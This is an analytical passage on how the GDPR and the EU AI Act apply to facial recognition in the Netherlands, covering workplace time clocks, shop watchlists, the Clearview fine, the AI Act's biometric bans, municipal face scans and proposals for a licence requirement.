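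The Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), which registers and advises businesses, is more encouraging to employers, advising that an employee's consent can be valid if there is a real alternative. The AP also requires an alternative, but does not consider it enough. In the fingerprint case, it held that the availability of the tag did not by itself show that anyone had agreed to the scan. An employer who followed the KVK's advice would still have to ask each worker, record the answer and prove that those who declined came to no harm.

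The KVK and the AP are further apart on time clocks. The company cited a state secretary's 2018 statement that there must always be an alternative to fingerprints for recording hours. The AP pointed out that, according to the same statement, the alternative must also be the only method offered. It concluded that an employer may not use fingerprints for this purpose at all, because a tag is sufficient. An employer who installs a face scanner next to a badge reader might therefore satisfy the KVK and still break the law in the AP's view.

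The AP's argument seems to rule out face scans at pools too, since a wristband is sufficient there, yet the AP allows them with consent. Workplaces differ because employees are under pressure to consent, but the guidelines leave room for exceptions. The KVK's advice is therefore defensible as a statement of what the GDPR can allow, but risky as a basis for buying a time clock. An optional scan would also fail to solve the employer's problem, because a worker who wants a colleague to clock in for him would keep using the tag.

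Employers appear to be using face scans anyway. On 2 December 2026, the members of parliament Kathmann and Patijn (2026), in *Illegale biometrische scans bij bedrijven*, asked the government about a news report in which experts said that companies such as DHL, Randstad and YoungCapital were using face scans illegally. They also asked whether ministers had known about this. Randstad and YoungCapital are employment agencies, so many of the people they deal with do not have a job yet. The guidelines that the AP applied to the fingerprint company raise the same doubts about consent from future employees. An applicant who needs work this week may find it even harder to refuse than someone with a permanent contract.

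## Public spaces and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has restricted facial recognition alongside the GDPR since 2 February 2025. It regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk of each use, and Article 5 bans the uses that lawmakers found unacceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine bans. Four concern biometrics, but none of these prohibits a shop from comparing its customers with a watchlist.

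The AP had wanted a broader ban. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national privacy regulators cooperate, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Wolfsen supported them, arguing in Security Management's *Privacytoezichthouders pleiten voor verbod op gezichtsherkenning* that any help the systems might give against crime was not worth everyone's freedom. That October, the Dutch cabinet rejected absolute bans because they leave no room to weigh the interests in a particular case. It preferred to set conditions that intrusive systems must meet before anyone uses them. The final Act is closer to the cabinet's position, with a few narrow bans and conditions for most other biometric systems.

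### The four bans

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means copying facial images in bulk from the internet or security camera footage. The ban has no exceptions, but it covers only untargeted scraping. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, a tool is untargeted under the Commission's guidelines if it takes in as much as possible from different sources without focusing on a particular person or group. The provision therefore does not ban a tool that gathers pictures of one named suspect. Temporary databases also count, so a company could not avoid the ban by deleting its copies every night.

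Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, notes in its response to an AP consultation that the ban also covers systems that infer intentions. A supermarket may not use a camera to check whether its cashiers are cheerful, but it could use the same software on customers without breaking this ban, because customers are not at work. The Veesion software that Jumbo tried out would probably have fallen outside the ban for the same reason, even if a court saw a suspicious movement as a sign of an intention to steal.

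The AP doubts that AI can measure emotions. In Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*, Wolfsen said that people and cultures express emotions differently and that a fast heartbeat does not always mean fear. The AP asked for views on the ban on emotion recognition in October 2024, and published a summary of the replies and its next steps in February 2025 (PONT Data&Privacy, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition*, 2025).

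Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer certain sensitive traits. NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, lists these as race, political views, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Gender is not on the list, although the two European bodies asked in 2021 for a ban on sorting people by gender. This provision therefore does not ban the AP's example of a mall that counts men and women either.

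The mall's system might still be high-risk, which means the AI Act permits it under strict conditions. Struycken's 2024 letter to the Tweede Kamer gives sorting by gender as an example of biometric categorisation. The Act can cover such a system because its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's and does not require that the data allow unique identification.

Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. "Remote" means that the system can identify people from a distance without their taking part, and "real-time" that it does so without significant delay. The Act makes an exception for three purposes:

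- searching for missing persons, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to people's lives or safety;
- finding suspects of certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police need permission from a court or an independent authority, in advance unless the case is urgent. They also need a national law that allows the use. Struycken wrote in October 2024 that his ministry was studying whether Dutch law should contain any of these exceptions.

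### A shop camera and a police camera

A supermarket might use a system like the one in Alphen aan den Rijn, which compares everyone at the entrance with photographs of banned customers. The supermarket is a publicly accessible space under the AI Act, since privately owned places count if anyone can walk in. But the shopkeeper is not a law enforcement authority, so the ban on real-time identification does not apply to him unless he acts on behalf of the police. The ban on scraping does not apply because his watchlist contains his own pictures of particular people. He also does not infer emotions or sort customers by religion, so the prohibitions on those practices do not apply either.

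A shop's use of facial recognition to prevent theft fails under the GDPR for the reasons the AP gave in Alphen. The visitors have not consented, and preventing theft is not a substantial public interest. The AI Act does not change this. Article 5 states that the real-time ban leaves Article 9 GDPR intact for purposes other than law enforcement, and recital 39 notes that national privacy regulators have already prohibited such uses under Article 9. Recital 63 adds that the high-risk label does not make a system lawful under other legislation, so a shop's system could meet every technical requirement of the AI Act and still be unlawful to use.

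Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in a railway station to look for people on a list of wanted persons. If the list contained only a man suspected of murder, the police might be able to use an exception, but only with a Dutch law that provides for it and permission from a court or independent authority. The camera would be covered by a separate Dutch act on police data, not the GDPR. That act allows the police to process biometric data only where this is necessary and supplements other police data. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Ministers van Justitie en Veiligheid en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021) explained that the AI Act, then a draft, would add to the rules on police data and would not itself provide a basis for using facial recognition.

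According to the same letter, the Dutch police did not use real-time facial recognition in public at the time. They used only a system called CATCH, which checks afterwards whether an unknown person in images of a crime is already in a police database. The real-time ban does not cover that kind of search. Dutch courts have been cautious about the results and have ruled that a hit alone is not sufficient evidence, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Netherlands*.

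In the Netherlands, a shop that scans all its visitors with live facial recognition has no exception it can realistically use, although legislation could give the police a narrow permission. A retailer who reads only the AI Act could easily conclude that the technology is forbidden to the police and open to everyone else.

### Clearview and the faces already collected

The AP decided on 16 May 2024 to fine Clearview AI, more than eight months before the scraping ban took effect. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the violations behind the €30.5 million fine. Clearview had no legal basis for handling the data of people in the Netherlands, and it broke the GDPR's Article 9 ban by processing their biometric data. It did not inform people properly, left two requests for access to personal data unanswered and did nothing to make such requests easier. It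 had no representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of companies like it based outside the EU. The AP also issued four orders to end the continuing violations, each backed by a penalty.

Clearview offered the service to law enforcement agencies and public defenders. But the company is not itself a police force, so the AP could apply the GDPR to it.

The AI Act would simplify part of such a case. A supervisor would have to show that a tool gathers faces indiscriminately for a facial recognition database, but would not have to examine whether the company had a legal basis for each step. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the scraping ban covers only building or expanding a database. If a company had stopped scraping in January 2025 and kept selling searches of the faces it already had, a regulator would still need the GDPR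 to stop it. The GDPR also gives people the right to find out whether they are in the database.

Camera glasses could supply new pictures for searches like these. The AP's study of six models, part of its second warning about such glasses in November 2026, found two problems that would matter if a wearer tried to identify strangers, though this warning did not deal with recognition either. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the recording lights on nearly all of them were hard to see and easy to tape over, so people may not notice the camera. The AI functions also sent data to external servers, often outside the EU. The AP does not accept external storage of biometric data even when people scan their own faces to unlock something, so a wearer who scanned strangers this way could hardly rely on the exemption for personal use.

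### Later dates and a possible change for verification

The four bans already apply, but the rules for high-risk systems do not yet. These rules cover remote biometric identification that Article 5 does not ban, including a shop's watchlist camera and later police searches. Suppliers will have to make sure these systems are accurate and check them for bias. Organisations that use them will have to monitor them and keep them under human control.

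Struycken's letter still gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament moved it to 2 December 2027 by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. One reason was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that help suppliers show they comply. By October they had published only one standard, on quality management. The GDPR already restricts face scanning by shops and continues to apply during the delay.

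This omnibus also leaves the GDPR's rules on verification unchanged, but the Commission proposed changing them in a separate digital omnibus in November 2025. That proposal would allow verification if the person concerned has sole control of the biometric data or the means needed for the check. An employee could then open a gate with a template on her own phone, and her employer would not need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest to lift the Article 9 ban. A central database of staff templates would not qualify. A watchlist would not qualify either, because it is used to identify people. The proposal is similar to the AP's conditions for unlocking a phone but would extend the idea to organisations.

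The AP has prepared for a role in supervising the AI Act. It said in *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024) that it was taking the lead as coordinating supervisor of algorithms and AI. Its first consultation on the AI bans, *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (2024), states that the Act's supervisors have to explain how they will apply the bans. In November 2024, the AP and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, issued final advice on how to divide supervision of the Act, including the oversight of prohibited AI, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

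Such advice does not give the AP powers, since each member state has to designate its own supervisors by law. The Act limits that choice for biometric systems in law enforcement, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The AP can already use its GDPR powers against a shop.

### Face scans at the town hall

The AI Act hardly restricts municipalities' scanners. The compulsory face comparison at Enschede's counters is verification, which the Act does not treat as remote biometric identification, so the system is neither banned nor high-risk on that ground. According to the AP, however, Article 9 of the GDPR applies to it in full.

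Like Enschede, more than half of Dutch municipalities use automatic face comparison, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meer dan helft gemeenten gebruikt gezichtsscans bij vaststellen identiteit* (2026). Neighbouring Losser has made it compulsory for passports and identity cards. Enschede's list of services is longer and includes arranging a marriage, reporting a death and applying for naturalisation, as Security.NL reported.

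Consent cannot justify a compulsory scan, and a resident who needs a passport cannot apply in another town instead. A municipality could try to rely on the authentication exception in Article 29 UAVG, which since September 2026 mentions lawful access to services. It would have to show that preventing identity fraud at its counters is a substantial public interest and that staff cannot do this well enough without software. Its case seems stronger than a supermarket's, at least for passports, because someone who obtains a genuine passport under a false name can use it for years, but it is much weaker for reporting a death.

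State secretary Van der Burg made the practical argument for the software in his answers to parliament in November 2026. He said that passport photographs can be ten years old, that people's appearance changes, and that counter staff have a limited ability to recognise faces reliably. He added that the software should support staff and that algorithms alone should not make the decisions. These are reasons a municipality might want the software, but not evidence of how often fraud occurs or how much of it the scans prevent.

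The AP's concern about the missing legal basis matches the cabinet's position in its 2021 letter on facial recognition in public spaces. The cabinet wrote that public bodies usually need an explicit power in an act of parliament. Parliament can then decide whether the intrusion is necessary and set the same limits for everyone. Instead, municipalities bought the software first, and each judged its necessity in its own DPIA.

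Van der Burg now wants to amend the Passport Act and the laws on identity cards and the population register to make face comparison a standard part of applying for passports and identity cards and of registering as a resident. He has not said when the bills will appear. The plan he described may not cover everything Enschede does. A couple arranging their wedding there might still face a scan without an explicit legal basis, unless parliament goes further or the municipality stops.

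The ministry does not know which municipalities have the required privacy safeguards in place. Supervision is up to their own data protection officers and the AP.

### An inventory and a licence

Kathmann's motion of May 2024, an attempt to close this kind of gap, asked the government to map the use of facial recognition by public and private organisations. Where the law did not explicitly allow a use, the government should either quickly provide a legal basis, if the use was desirable, or end it. The motion also asked for a study of a licence requirement for facial recognition in public space. A civil servants' memo, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Kamerbrief gezichtsherkenning naar aanleiding van de motie Kathmann* (2024), summed up the worry behind the motion as organisations using facial recognition even though the law forbids most of it.

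Struycken shared the concern, but in his reply of October 2024 he offered no separate inventory. He pointed instead to the AI Act's register of high-risk systems, which he expected to give an increasingly complete picture. The register will cover only part of what Kathmann asked about. Suppliers have to register their products and public bodies have to register their use, but private users do not have to register. The register could therefore show that a watchlist system is for sale in Europe without showing which supermarkets have installed it. Police systems go into a section that the public cannot see. Municipal face comparison will probably be missing, since verification is not high-risk. According to the memo, registration was expected to become compulsory in August 2026, but the postponement of the high-risk rules presumably delays that too.

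The GDPR clearly allows for some forms of advance permission, which weakens Struycken's main argument against a licence, that advance permits fit poorly with the regulation's reliance on organisations' own responsibility. Article 9(4) GDPR lets member states add further conditions for processing biometric data, and Article 36(5) lets them require prior authorisation from the regulator for tasks in the public interest. EU law might still limit the design of a Dutch licence, particularly for private companies.

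The Rathenau Institute's proposal in *Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* goes further than Kathmann's, because it allows licences only for verification and bans identification in public space outright. The institute considered the risks too great for existing law to protect people adequately. A statutory ban would presumably remove the need to argue about substantial public interests for each shop. It would also rule out identification in the rare cases where it might be justified, which was the cabinet's 2021 objection to absolute bans.

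A licence requirement would make enforcement easier, an advantage that Struycken's reply did not address. To prove a violation today, the AP has to examine an organisation's purpose, its alternatives and how it asked for consent. If a licence were required, an inspector who found a face scanner could begin by asking to see it. Some shops would scan without a licence, as some now scan without a DPIA, but showing that they were breaking the law would take far less work. The AP, or whoever issued the licences, would need staff to assess applications, so the overall saving would depend on how many organisations applied.
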